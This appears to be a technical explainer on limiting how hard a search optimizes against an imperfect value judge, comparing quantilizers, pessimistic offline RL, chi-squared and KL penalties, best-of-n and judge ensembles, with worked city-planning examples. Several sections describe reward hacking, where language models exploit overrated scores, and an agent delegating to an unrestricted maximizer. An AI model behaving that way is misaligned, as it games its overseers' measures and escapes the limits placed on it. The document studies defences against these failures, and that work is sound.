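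Evaluators can also look for the cliff directly. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes an audit that measures true value as a function of score rank, using candidates that already have labels. Like a quantilizer, the audit depends only on the order of the scores. It suits quantilization well because a judge can score 10,000 reference plans quickly, and people then have to assess only the top 100 to learn how good the top 1 percent really is. They could still miss a plan so rare that it doesn't appear among the 10,000, but the quantilizer would seldom return that plan either.

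### A few bits of choice

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is just an optimizer with a short output. If a fixed list of plans is drawn at random from the reference, about one in every 1/q plans belongs to the top fraction q. An optimizer can therefore find one near the start of the list and identify it by its position, which takes about log₂(1/q) bits plus a constant. The logarithm is 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and about 20 bits for q = 0.000001.

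The argument also works in reverse if the reference gives higher probability to plans with shorter descriptions. A plan that takes n bits to describe then has a reference probability of at least roughly 2⁻ⁿ, and a quantilizer with q slightly below that probability returns this plan or one that scores at least as high. The critics conclude that quantilization is no safer than limiting how much a powerful AI system can output, a safeguard researchers had already judged inadequate.

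The comparison is sound for scores, but how dangerous a few bits are depends on the reference. If ordinary planners wrote the plans, two bits of selection can only yield the best of four ordinary plans. The danger comes from references that give noticeable probability to short instructions such as "run a program that searches for the highest-scoring plan". Cohen and colleagues' theorem concerned an imitator of this kind, and their policy needed extra code to switch to pursuing the reward. If that code takes 30 bits, a quantilizer could make the switch certain only with q near one in a billion. At q = 0.01, the switch would remain extremely unlikely.

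Limiting an optimizer can also be worthwhile in itself. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective defined by outcomes causes a catastrophe, while simple or random behavior is safe. They also prove that constraining capability by the right amount both averts the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. If a quantilizer does resemble an optimizer with a few bits of output, this second result favors using one, provided that the designer picks a suitable q.

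### Handing the job to a maximizer

An agent that only seeks a good enough result might get it by building a maximizer to do the work. MIRI replies that a quantilizer can avoid this if its reference distribution gives such delegation a very low probability. If ordinary planners would give an unrestricted optimizer control of a city one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most one time in 10,000.

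The reply is weaker when delegation is common. If 5 percent of ordinary plans hand the traffic lights to software that maximizes a single score, and the judge gives those plans its highest scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 will always choose one. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents. Evaluators therefore have to check what the reference plans delegate, and to what kind of system, because the limit on the quantilizer's choice of plan doesn't apply to the systems that plan sets up.

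### Language models

Researchers have published little on quantilizing language models under that name. LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design, and most of the writing it lists predates 2025. In a comment thread on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, a proponent of risk-averse AI says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Sampling many answers and choosing at random among the best requires no training, but it takes about 1/q samples for each answer, which rules out very small values of q.

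Among related methods published under other names, the closest is in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). It draws N answers from a language model, keeps the top N/M by score and returns one of those at random, which makes it a sampled quantilizer with q = 1/M. In ordinary best-of-N, increasing N makes the selection stricter and eventually leads to reward hacking. When M is fixed, increasing N only makes the method a more accurate approximation to the quantilizer, and Sriraman and Block prove that performance does not decay as N grows.

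They measure performance by win rate, the chance that a returned answer is truly better than an ordinary one, with ties counting half. They measure the judge's error by how often it ranks two ordinary answers wrongly. Both measures suit a method that uses only the order of the scores. But a win rate doesn't measure how bad the losses are. A slightly worse than average answer and a catastrophic one each count as one loss, so for city plans this guarantee would have to be used alongside Taylor's bound on hidden cost.

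Researchers have also tested softer forms of random selection. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) includes an experiment in which the judge is correct except on the answers it scores highest. True reward under best-of-n eventually fell as n increased. A softer version, which gives higher-scoring answers more probability without always taking the top one, reached the peak and avoided the decline once the researchers had tuned it. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a similar rule on models that control robots, choosing among 75 candidate actions. Spreading the probability across several high-scoring candidates is meant to prevent a single overestimated score from deciding the choice.

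## Marking down plans the judge is unsure about

KL penalties and quantilizers limit how far a search moves from familiar plans, but they leave the judge's scores unchanged. Pessimism lowers each plan's score according to how wrong the judge might be, and the search then looks for the plan with the highest lowered score. An unfamiliar plan can still win if its score is the highest after the deduction. The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed record of past decisions, such as hospital treatments or human driving, and can't test decisions of its own.

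### Why the highest estimate is often wrong

An ordinary reinforcement learning program can correct its overestimates by acting. If it overestimates an action, it takes the action, receives less reward than predicted and lowers the estimate. An offline program learns only from recorded data, so it can't make this correction. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) describe the resulting errors in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The program learns a Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward it will earn after taking action a in state s. It fits each estimate to the recorded reward plus the estimated value of the action it would take next. That action may never appear in the records, in which case the program has no data on its results. Because the program chooses actions with high estimates, it tends to choose ones it has overestimated, and those errors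 then inflate its estimates for earlier steps.

Bad luck in the records has the same effect, even with a single decision and no neural network. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) considers a program that averages the recorded results of each action and picks the action with the highest average. Suppose a city has records on 100 kinds of project, all with a true value of 0, and single results vary with a standard deviation of 1. It has tried 99 of them 100 times each and the last one only once. The highest of the 99 well-tested averages will be about 0.25. The last project's single result is higher than that about 40 percent of the time, and in those cases it averages nearly 1. If all the projects had been tested equally, the program would pick the last one only 1 percent of the time. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation, because the choice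 and the error both depend on the same data.

### Subtracting a margin for error

A program that can experiment often adds a bonus to uncertain actions so that it tries them and learns. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that offline methods instead subtract a penalty that grows with the uncertainty, which gives a lower confidence bound. In the table, residents' ratings of single projects have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the margin is two standard errors, or 0.6 divided by the square root of the number of projects.

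| Project | Times tried | Average rating | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus lanes | 400 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Tram line | 36 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Cable car | 4 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The pessimistic rule chooses the tram line. The cable car may really be worth 0.85, but four examples are too few to rely on.

Jin and colleagues prove a guarantee for this rule. Let Γ(y) be the margin for plan y, and suppose that the judge's error on every plan is at most that plan's margin. Let ŷ be the plan with the highest lower bound and y* the plan with the highest true value. For a single decision, the proof has three steps:

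1. V(ŷ) ≥ J(ŷ) − Γ(ŷ), because the margin covers the error.
2. J(ŷ) − Γ(ŷ) ≥ J(y*) − Γ(y*), because ŷ has the highest lower bound.
3. J(y*) ≥ V(y*) − Γ(y*), again because the margin covers the error. So V(ŷ) ≥ V(y*) − 2Γ(y*).

The loss is at most twice the margin on the best plan, however many bad plans the judge is unsure about. If bus lanes are the best project in the table, the loss from choosing the tram line is at most 0.06, but if the cable car is best, the loss could be as high as 0.6. For a series of decisions, the loss is at most twice the sum of the margins along the path the best policy would take.

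Finding margins that are large enough for every plan at once is difficult. Jin and colleagues construct them for problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in a known list of features. The margin is small for actions whose features resemble those in the records and large for combinations of features that the records hardly contain. If the records cover the best policy well, the loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of recorded runs. No method can do better in the worst case, except by factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

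Learning the reward from people's choices makes the margins harder to construct, because errors in the learned reward carry over into the planning. Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, still find valid margins, and their loss shrinks at the same rate. But there is no known list of features that determines what informed people would think of a city plan. The guarantee also needs a limit on the error for each plan, which a random sample of labeled plans can't provide.

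### Conservative Q-Learning

Kumar and colleagues avoid the need for explicit margins by training the value estimates to be low where the records are thin. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) chooses the Q-function that minimizes

α × (E_μ[Q] − E_data[Q]) + ½ E_data[(Q − target)²].

The last term is ordinary fitting, which pulls each estimate toward the recorded reward plus the estimated value of the next step. The first term, E_μ[Q], is the average estimate over actions drawn from a distribution μ, and minimizing it pushes those estimates down. Kumar and colleagues choose μ to resemble how the program currently selects actions, so the push falls on the actions with the highest estimates. The second term has a minus sign, so it pushes up the estimates for recorded actions. Without it, training would also undervalue these actions, even though the program has data on them. The setting α controls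 the strength of both pushes.

For a single decision, the solution is simple. Let p₀ be the distribution of recorded plans, p₁ the distribution the search wants to use, and T(y) the estimate from ordinary fitting. With μ = p₁, setting the derivative for each plan to zero gives

Q(y) = T(y) − α(w(y) − 1),

where w(y) is the density ratio. With α = 0.05, a plan that the search makes 11 times as likely loses 0.5. A plan it has stopped proposing gains 0.05, so the lowered estimate is not a lower bound for every plan. Averaged over the search's own plans, the deduction is α(C − 1), which is never negative. Kumar and colleagues prove the general result for many steps, including noise in the data. The program's average estimate of its own policy is then a lower bound on that policy's true value, with high probability, if α is large enough. The α this requires shrinks as the records grow.

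According to Kumar and colleagues, CQL takes fewer than 20 lines of extra code and often reached two to five times the final return of earlier methods. On several realistic datasets of human behavior, it was the only method that did better than plain imitation. But it can mark actions down too far. Kim and Oh (2026) reduce this problem in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by learning from several recorded steps at a time, which keeps the estimates closer to the value of the recorded behavior. They prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as the one that produced the records.

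### Choosing one design from scored examples

City planners usually have a set of plans with panel verdicts and want one good new plan, rather than a policy for thousands of small steps. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) addresses this version of the problem. A program has a fixed list of designs, such as protein sequences or robot bodies, with a measured value for each, and must propose a better design without testing any new ones. The usual approach is to fit a model to the values and then adjust a design until the model's prediction is as high as possible. This search tends to end at designs that are worthless or invalid, because the model overestimates those most.

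Their remedy is to run the search during training and correct what it finds:

1. Take a design from the list and adjust it for 50 small steps, each in the direction that raises the model's prediction fastest.
2. Train the model to predict a lower value for the adjusted design and a higher value for the original, while still fitting the measured values.
3. Repeat with other designs throughout training.
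4. When training ends, start from the best design on the list and adjust it for 50 steps. Return the result.

The final search takes as many steps as the searches in training, so it stays in the area where training has lowered the model's predictions. If this downward push is too weak, the model still overestimates, and if it is too strong, the search can't leave the list. Trabucco and colleagues set the strength of the push by limiting how far the average prediction for adjusted designs may exceed the average for originals. One limit worked for all their continuous tasks and another for all their discrete ones. The method was best on four of seven tasks, and overall it scored 1.16 times as high as the best earlier method.

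A version for city plans could have a language model rewrite familiar plans to raise the judge's score, then train the judge to score the rewritten plans lower. This needs no new panels, because the training treats any unusually large gain in score as a probable error. The training would also lower the scores of rewritten plans that really are better. The guarantee in Trabucco and colleagues' paper covers only designs near the original list, and a stronger search than the one used in training could still find plans the judge has not learned to mark down.

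### Why a chi-squared penalty is pessimistic

The average deduction in CQL, α(C − 1), equals 2α times the chi-squared divergence, so a search that maximized the average score after this deduction would maximize the original average minus a chi-squared penalty. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues argue that this penalty suits language models because it tracks how wrong a judge could be on the plans the search returns.

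The argument starts from the change-of-measure bound on expected error, √(C × ε²), where ε² is the judge's mean squared error on reference plans.

1. True value is at least the score minus the error, so E₁[V] ≥ E₁[J] − √(C × ε²).
2. For any positive β, √(C × ε²) is at most βC/2 + ε²/(2β), because the geometric mean of two numbers is never more than their average.
3. Since C = 1 + 2χ², this gives E₁[V] ≥ E₁[J] − βχ² − (β/2 + ε²/(2β)).

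The part in brackets is the same for every search, so maximizing the score minus β times the chi-squared divergence maximizes a lower bound on true value. The same is not true of a KL penalty. In an earlier example, C was about 101 even though the KL divergence was only 0.08 nats, so the possible error can be large even when the KL penalty is small.

The same steps show how the result compares with any other way of choosing plans, called a comparator. If the comparator has coverage coefficient C, the pessimistic search loses at most

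√(C × ε²) + βC/2 + ε²/(2β)

relative to it. Setting β = ε/√C reduces this to 2√(C × ε²). The C in this formula belongs to the comparator, whereas a search without pessimism can be misled by any badly covered plan it might choose. The reference itself has C = 1, so the pessimistic search can't do much worse than familiar plans unless β is badly chosen.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with the earlier case of two rare answers, one excellent and one worthless. Neither appears in the n comparisons, so the judge may rank them the wrong way round. The other two possible answers are a safe one, with a reference probability of one half and a true reward of 0.5, and a common one that is worthless. The table shows the best distribution under each penalty when n = 1,000.

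| β | KL: safe answer | KL: overrated answer | Chi-squared: safe answer | Chi-squared: overrated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 94% | 2.6% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 100% | 97% | 3% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 100% | 75% | 25% |

Neither penalty can find the excellent answer, since the data contain nothing about it. The KL penalty works here only within a narrow range of β, and Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate example in which no β works well. This is because a plan's probability grows exponentially with its score under a KL penalty, but only linearly under a chi-squared penalty. With scores from 0 to 1 and β = 0.05, switching from KL to chi-squared lowers the largest possible density ratio from about 485 million to 21.

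Developers can use this in training by changing one line of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO scores a plan by the logarithm of its density ratio, and chi-squared preference optimization uses the ratio plus its logarithm instead. It keeps the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can set some probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks DPO's rearrangement. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss relative to any comparator shrinks with the square root of C/n. However, the guarantee also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best β depends on the comparator's C, which developers don't know.

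### The two sides of best-of-n

Many systems don't retrain the model at all and rely on best-of-n instead. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, a 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues, measures what this loses relative to a comparator with coverage coefficient C. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, and with scores from 0 to 1, the loss is at most

C/n + √(n × ε²),

provided that n is somewhat larger than C. The first term falls as n rises, because a larger sample is more likely to include an answer as good as the comparator's. The second term grows because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely as it was under the reference. Its own coverage coefficient can therefore reach n, which goes straight into the error bound. For ε = 0.01 and C = 16, the two terms are:

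| n | Missing good answers | Picking overrated ones | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 200 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even with the best n, the bound on the loss is proportional to ε^(2/3), which is larger than the ε a pessimistic search can reach. Huang and colleagues show that for any n, some combination of reference, judge and true reward makes best-of-n lose about that much, so the bound isn't an artifact of the proof. The loss occurs because n has to be large to find good answers but small to avoid overrated ones.

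Best-of-n does nearly as well as any method if the comparator raises the probability of all its plans by a similar factor. For example, if the comparator draws evenly from the best 5 percent of reference plans, its largest and average density ratios are both 20, and an n of a few times 20 is close to ideal.

### A limit for every method

Some loss is unavoidable. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method of selecting answers, and for any C of at least 16 that the reference allows, there is a case in which the method loses at least

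¼ × √(C × ε²)

relative to a comparator with coverage coefficient no larger than C. More computing power doesn't help, because what is missing is information about true value.

For example, suppose the reference plans fall into 16 equally likely groups and the judge scores every plan 0.5. That score is right for 15 groups, but the plans in the other group are really worth 0.9. The mean squared error is 0.4²/16 = 0.01, so ε = 0.1. A comparator that always picks from the 0.9 group has C = 16 and an expected value of 0.9. A method that uses only the scores can't distinguish the groups, so its expected value is 0.525 if any of the 16 is equally likely to be the 0.9 group. The loss is 0.375, well above the theorem's minimum of 0.1.

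In this case the judge overrates nothing and the search does no harm, but the city misses a good plan because the judge underrated it. The theorem therefore limits both how much any method can gain from an imperfect judge and how safely it can use one. Only a smaller ε or a reference that makes good plans more common can improve the limit.

### Inference-Time Pessimism

Huang and colleagues' own algorithm, Inference-Time Pessimism, separates the two jobs that n does in best-of-n. The number of samples determines how thoroughly it searches, and β determines how cautious it is. It draws from the best distribution under a chi-squared penalty without training anything:

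1. Draw n plans from the reference and score them.
2. Find a cutoff λ such that the average of max(J(y) − λ, 0) over the sample equals β. A small β gives a high cutoff.
3. Draw fresh plans one at a time. Reject any plan that scores below λ, and accept any other with probability (J(y) − λ)/(R − λ), where R is the highest possible score.
4. Return the first accepted plan. If the method has rejected n plans, draw one more and return that.

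With R = 1 and λ = 0.6, the method accepts a plan scoring 1.0 whenever it draws one, a plan scoring 0.8 half the time, and a plan scoring 0.7 a quarter of the time. A quantilizer also has a cutoff, but it treats all plans above the cutoff alike.

The method needs roughly R/β draws. Sampling from the KL-penalized distribution in the same way could take exp(R/β), which is far more when β is small. Up to constant factors, the method's loss relative to a comparator is at most √(C × ε²) + βC + ε²/β. With β = ε/√C, this matches the unavoidable loss, so no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Drawing more samples can't raise the loss above this bound, although performance may still get worse if it started out better than the bound. Evaluators can measure ε but have to guess C, because they don't know how rare their hoped-for plans are.

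Huang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and science questions with known answers. The table shows results for Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with n = 8,192 for best-of-n. Each cell gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single unselected answer, first for Inference-Time Pessimism with the best β and then for best-of-n.

| Questions | OASST judge (1.4 billion parameters) | Gemma judge (2 billion) | Llama judge (3 billion) | ArmoRM judge (7 billion) |
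|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.9, −5.6 | 5.6, 4.1 | 12.0, 12.1 | 12.4, 13.1 |
| MMLU, mathematics and chemistry | −0.7, −5.6 | 14.3, 7.6 | 24.5, 25.4 | 21.1, 16.2 |
| MATH, advanced mathematics | 3.4, 3.3 | 18.4, 15.4 | 41.5, 41.7 | 26.7, 21.7 |

Pessimism had the higher average in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. It helped most with the weaker judges. With the smallest judge on GSM8K, best-of-n gave worse answers than no selection, while pessimism gave answers about as good as no selection. Huang and colleagues suggest that the gaps were small because each answer was either right or wrong. The ideal comparator then draws evenly from the right answers, and best-of-n already does well in that case. City plans vary by degrees, so the theory allows a larger difference there, but these experiments don't test it.

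### Ensembles and scores with a spread

A chi-squared penalty depends only on how far the search has shifted probability. It treats two equally rare plans alike, even if the judge is reliable on only one of them. To treat them differently, evaluators need an estimate of how uncertain the judge's score is for each plan.

The usual approach is an ensemble, a group of judges trained separately on the same task. If they disagree about a plan, at least some of them must be wrong. Evaluators can average the scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty for the spread from the average. Taking the lowest score is the same method the pessimistic imitator used with probabilities. Suppose three judges give a plan 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. The average is 0.73 and the lowest is 0.4. Subtracting half the variance from the average lowers it by only about 0.03, to 0.71, so a variance penalty has to be scaled to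 the range of the scores.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, tested whether disagreement among reward models signals unfamiliar material. They trained five reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B on people's preferences between answers. The models disagreed about as much on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text as on ordinary chat. Their disagreement also didn't track the noise the researchers added by reversing some of the training labels. The average of the five was still slightly more accurate than a single model on a standard test, at 84.8 percent against 82.9 percent.

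Their alternative is a single model that gives each answer a mean score and a standard deviation. Training fits both to people's comparisons of answers, so the standard deviation tends to grow when the model predicts a preference wrongly. An answer's uncertainty is the average overlap between its score distribution and those of other answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The final score is the mean minus a multiple of this overlap. The overlap rose on all the unfamiliar datasets. A language model optimized against an ordinary reward model reached its best win rate around step 600 and then declined. With the uncertainty penalty, it improved for longer and reached a higher peak.

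Overlap has a weakness as a defense against overrated plans, because an extreme score reduces it. Two distributions with standard deviation 1 overlap by 0.88 when their means differ by 1, but by only 0.14 when they differ by 4. Strong optimization searches for plans that the judge rates far above everything else. Such a plan would therefore look certain and escape most of the penalty, unless its standard deviation was also unusual.

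### Penalizing what looks unfamiliar

A third approach measures unfamiliarity directly. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) criticize Inference-Time Pessimism, which Block also worked on, as too conservative because it penalizes all unusual answers equally, whether or not the judge is likely to score them wrongly. Their method, caution, trains a small network to predict the judge's internal activity on ordinary answers. The network predicts well for the kinds of answers it has seen and badly for others, so its error indicates how unusual an answer is. Best-of-n then ranks answers by the judge's score minus a multiple of this error. Training the network requires typical answers but no labels.

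Yu and colleagues trained the network only on a language model's answers to GSM8K school mathematics problems. They tested it on new problems of that kind, harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best sample size and at n = 512.

| Ranking by | GSM8K: best, n = 512 | MATH-500: best, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard: best, n = 512 |
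|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score only | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Familiarity only | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

On the familiar task, combining the judge's score with the penalty worked best and nearly removed the decline at large n. On the two unfamiliar tasks, ignoring the judge and choosing the most typical-looking answer worked best. The penalty transferred to these tasks, but the judge's scores were bad enough that including them made the results worse. Yu and colleagues conclude that a less reliable judge calls for a heavier penalty. But applying this requires knowing that the judge is unreliable, which is hard on a new kind of plan.

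In one of their examples, the judge gave its highest score among 1,000 answers to a long, wrong solution that ignored the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. For another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th place to first. These results suggest that the network detects unusual formatting. That is useful in school mathematics, because answers that ignore the required format are often wrong too. For city plans, unusual presentation may be a poor guide to quality, and changing one word so that a plan removes a flood barrier instead of repairing it might barely change the prediction error.

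Larger networks predicted the judge's activity with about half the error but did slightly worse at preventing reward hacking. Yu and colleagues think the larger networks had also learned to predict the judge's activity on unusual answers. Predicting a random network's activity instead of the judge's worked much less well, reaching at most 74.9 percent at n = 512, compared with 81.0 percent. Prediction error is therefore an adjustable signal of unfamiliarity, but it is not guaranteed to exceed the judge's error, which Jin and colleagues' theorem requires.

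### When the judges make the same mistakes

Every method of combining an ensemble's scores relies on the judges making different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because the members share some of their errors. When every member overrates the same kind of answer, there is no disagreement to penalize, and even the lowest score is too high.

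The arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose k judges each have a mean squared error of ε², and their errors have an average correlation of ρ. If the errors average zero, the mean squared error of the judges' average score is

ε² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, five judges reduce the root-mean-square error from 0.1 to 0.077, and a thousand reduce it only to 0.071. Even with a thousand judges, the search's C could at most double for the same bound on expected error. The spread among the judges reveals only the part of their error that they don't share, so adding judges makes the estimate of the spread more precise but doesn't reveal the shared error.

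A strong search makes errors that the judges share a bigger problem. If each of five judges independently overrated 1 percent of plans, all five would overrate only one plan in 10 billion. But if one plan in 10,000 has a feature that misleads all of them, a search through a million plans will find about 100 such plans. Taking the lowest score removes nearly all the plans that only some judges overrate, but it leaves the plans that all five overrate at the top.

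Several language models used as value judges are likely to have this problem, since they learn from much the same text and developers often train them on similar examples of good answers. If that text presents confident, well-organized proposals as competent, all the judges may overrate a polished plan with a hidden drawback. A panel of the four language models that Schröder and colleagues tested could have agreed about many of the altered moral scenarios and still been wrong. One model given five different instructions or roles would probably make even more similar errors than five different models.

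Evaluators can measure the correlation between the judges' errors by checking, on plans that people have already judged, whether the judges overrate or underrate the same ones. They can then choose judges whose errors differ, for instance by pairing a language model with a model that forecasts travel times and housing costs from city records. But this measures shared errors only on familiar plans. Two judges that err independently on tram lines may still make the same mistake about a kind of city new to both, so people still need to check an unfamiliar plan when all the judges score it highly.

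## Comparing the limits on one example and setting their strength

A developer with one judge and one reference distribution can restrain the search with a KL penalty, a chi-squared penalty, a quantilizer or best-of-n. The choice matters most when the judge makes a rare but extreme error. How strict the limit should be depends on the damage such an error could do and on how accurate the judge is otherwise.

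### One bad plan in a million

Suppose the true values of reference plans are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the judge scores every plan correctly except one. That plan is worthless, has a reference probability of one in a million, and gets a score of S. With S = 1 it ties with the best ordinary plans, and with S = 3 it scores far above them.

| Limit | Average true value, S = 1 | C, S = 1 | Bad plans per million draws, S = 1 | Bad plans per million draws, S = 3 |
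|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.90 | 5 | 10 | 999,794 |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.85 | 3 | 4.5 | 24 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.990 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.995 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The results follow from the formulas in the earlier sections:

- The KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by exp(10 × score). For the ordinary plans, these products add up to (e¹⁰ − 1)/10 ≈ 2,203. For the bad plan, the product is 0.022 at S = 1 and about 10.7 million at S = 3. Its share of the total is therefore 0.001 percent in the first case and 99.98 percent in the second.
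- The chi-squared penalty gives a plan a density ratio of (score − λ)/0.1 if it scores above a cutoff λ, and zero otherwise. The ratios must average 1 over the reference, so (1 − λ)²/0.2 = 1 and λ ≈ 0.553. The ordinary plans it returns average λ + ⅔(1 − λ) ≈ 0.85. The bad plan's ratio is 4.5 at S = 1 and 24 at S = 3.
- The quantilizer keeps plans worth 0.99 to 1, which average 0.995, and makes each of them 100 times as likely.
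- The highest of n evenly spread draws averages n/(n + 1), which is 100/101 ≈ 0.990. The bad plan wins whenever it is among the 100 draws, which happens about once in 10,000 times.

These settings differ in strictness, so the table does not rank the methods. A fairer comparison adjusts each one until ordinary plans average 0.90:

| Limit | Setting | Bad plans per million draws, S = 1 | Bad plans per million draws, S = 3 |
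|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | q = 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
| Chi-squared penalty | β = 0.045 | 6.7 | 51 |
| Best-of-n | n = 9 | 9 | 9 |
| KL penalty | β = 0.1 | 10 | 999,794 |

At S = 1 the four methods differ by at most a factor of two. At S = 3 the KL penalty fails completely, while the others still work.

### Capping the judge's scale

Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, every extra 0.23 points multiplies a plan's odds by 10, so a one-in-a-million plan needs less than 1.4 extra points to make up for its rarity. The bad plan's chance is 18 percent at S = 2 and passes one half at S = 2.15. Under the chi-squared penalty, the chance grows only in proportion to the score, and S would have to be about 1,000 to bring it to 1 percent. The quantilizer and best-of-n use only the order of the scores, so any S of 1 or more has the same effect.

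Developers can keep a KL penalty effective by capping the scores, which here means treating every score above 1 as 1. This brings the bad plan's chance back to 0.001 percent. A sensible cap is the highest score that panels have confirmed on real plans. Dividing all scores by 3 also lowers S from 3 to 1, but it works less well. It squeezes the ordinary plans into the range from 0 to 0.33, where their scores differ too little to favor the better ones much under the penalty. The average true value falls to 0.74, and the bad plan's chance is still 0.27 percent.

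Fu, Zhao and colleagues tested caps while training a 2-billion-parameter model in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025). Lowering a fixed ceiling on the reward reduced the judge's score and increased the win rate against the starting model, much as raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 did. Their preferred method subtracts a reference answer's score from an answer's score and passes the difference through an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1. On one benchmark graded by another language model, the model trained this way beat the starting model 71 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for a model trained on raw scores.

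One form of capping had a win rate of zero in the same comparison. It cut scores off at one standard deviation from their running average, so the cap could rise along with the scores it was meant to limit. A cap for a value judge should therefore stay fixed during the search.

### Best-of-n as a limit

Best-of-n has no explicit penalty, but n itself limits the departure from the reference. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each plan when no two plans have the same score. Let F be the chance that a reference plan scores no higher than plan y, and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y if all n draws score no higher than y but not all score lower, so

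p₁(y) = Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ.

This is at most n × (F − F⁻) = n × p₀(y), so no plan becomes more than n times as likely as it was under p₀. Best-of-100 and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 both limit the increase to 100 times, but the quantilizer makes every plan it selects from 100 times as likely, so it gets slightly more value.

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, assumes continuous scores. If u is a plan's rank in the reference, from 0 to 1, the ratio of its density under best-of-n to its density under the reference is n × uⁿ⁻¹. Under best-of-n, log u averages −1/n, which gives the formula. For n = 100, the divergence is 3.6 nats.

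Beirami and colleagues prove that this is only an upper bound. If the reference has two equally likely plans, best-of-n almost always returns the better one as n grows. The true divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing without limit. The formula is nearly exact if n² times the probability of the most likely plan is far below 1, because the same plan then seldom appears twice in a sample. Whole city plans written out in text easily meet this condition. For a short list of plan types, which does not, the formula overstates how far the search is from the reference.

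### When the bad plan is a catastrophe

Now suppose the bad plan causes a loss of 1,000,000 instead of being worthless. The expected loss is the chance of adopting that plan times 1,000,000. It is 1 for the reference, 4.5 for the chi-squared penalty at S = 1, 10 for the KL penalty at S = 1, and 100 for the quantilizer and best-of-100, which adopt the bad plan with a chance of one in 10,000. Since no ordinary plan is worth more than 1, all of these are worse than adopting no plan, even plain imitation of the reference. Limits of this kind multiply the reference's risk, so the remedy has to be a safer reference or a separate check that catches the bad plan.

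For smaller losses, the best strength depends on the size of the loss. In this example, a quantilizer's ordinary plans have an average value of 1 − q/2. If the bad plan loses L, the expected loss is L/(1,000,000 × q). The average value minus the expected loss is largest at q = √(2L/1,000,000). The best q is 0.01 when L is 50 and 0.1 when L is 5,000. When L is 500,000, the best q is 1, which means no selection at all.

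### Starting from a tolerable loss

Evaluators rarely know how likely or how harmful the worst plan is, but they can state how much expected loss they will accept. The largest density ratio they can allow is that amount divided by the expected loss of reference plans. For example, if panels find no disasters among 3,000 reference plans, they can be 95 percent confident that at most about 0.1 percent of such plans are disasters. If the city tolerates a 1 percent chance of disaster, the largest allowed ratio is 10.

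For scores capped between 0 and 1, the next table shows the settings that guarantee a ratio of at most 20, along with the average true value each one reaches in the example.

| Limit | Setting that guarantees a ratio of at most 20 | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | q = 1/20 = 0.05 | 0.975 |
| Best-of-n | n = 20 | 0.952 |
| Chi-squared penalty | β = 1/19 ≈ 0.053 | 0.89 |
| KL penalty | β = 1/log 20 ≈ 0.33 | 0.72 |

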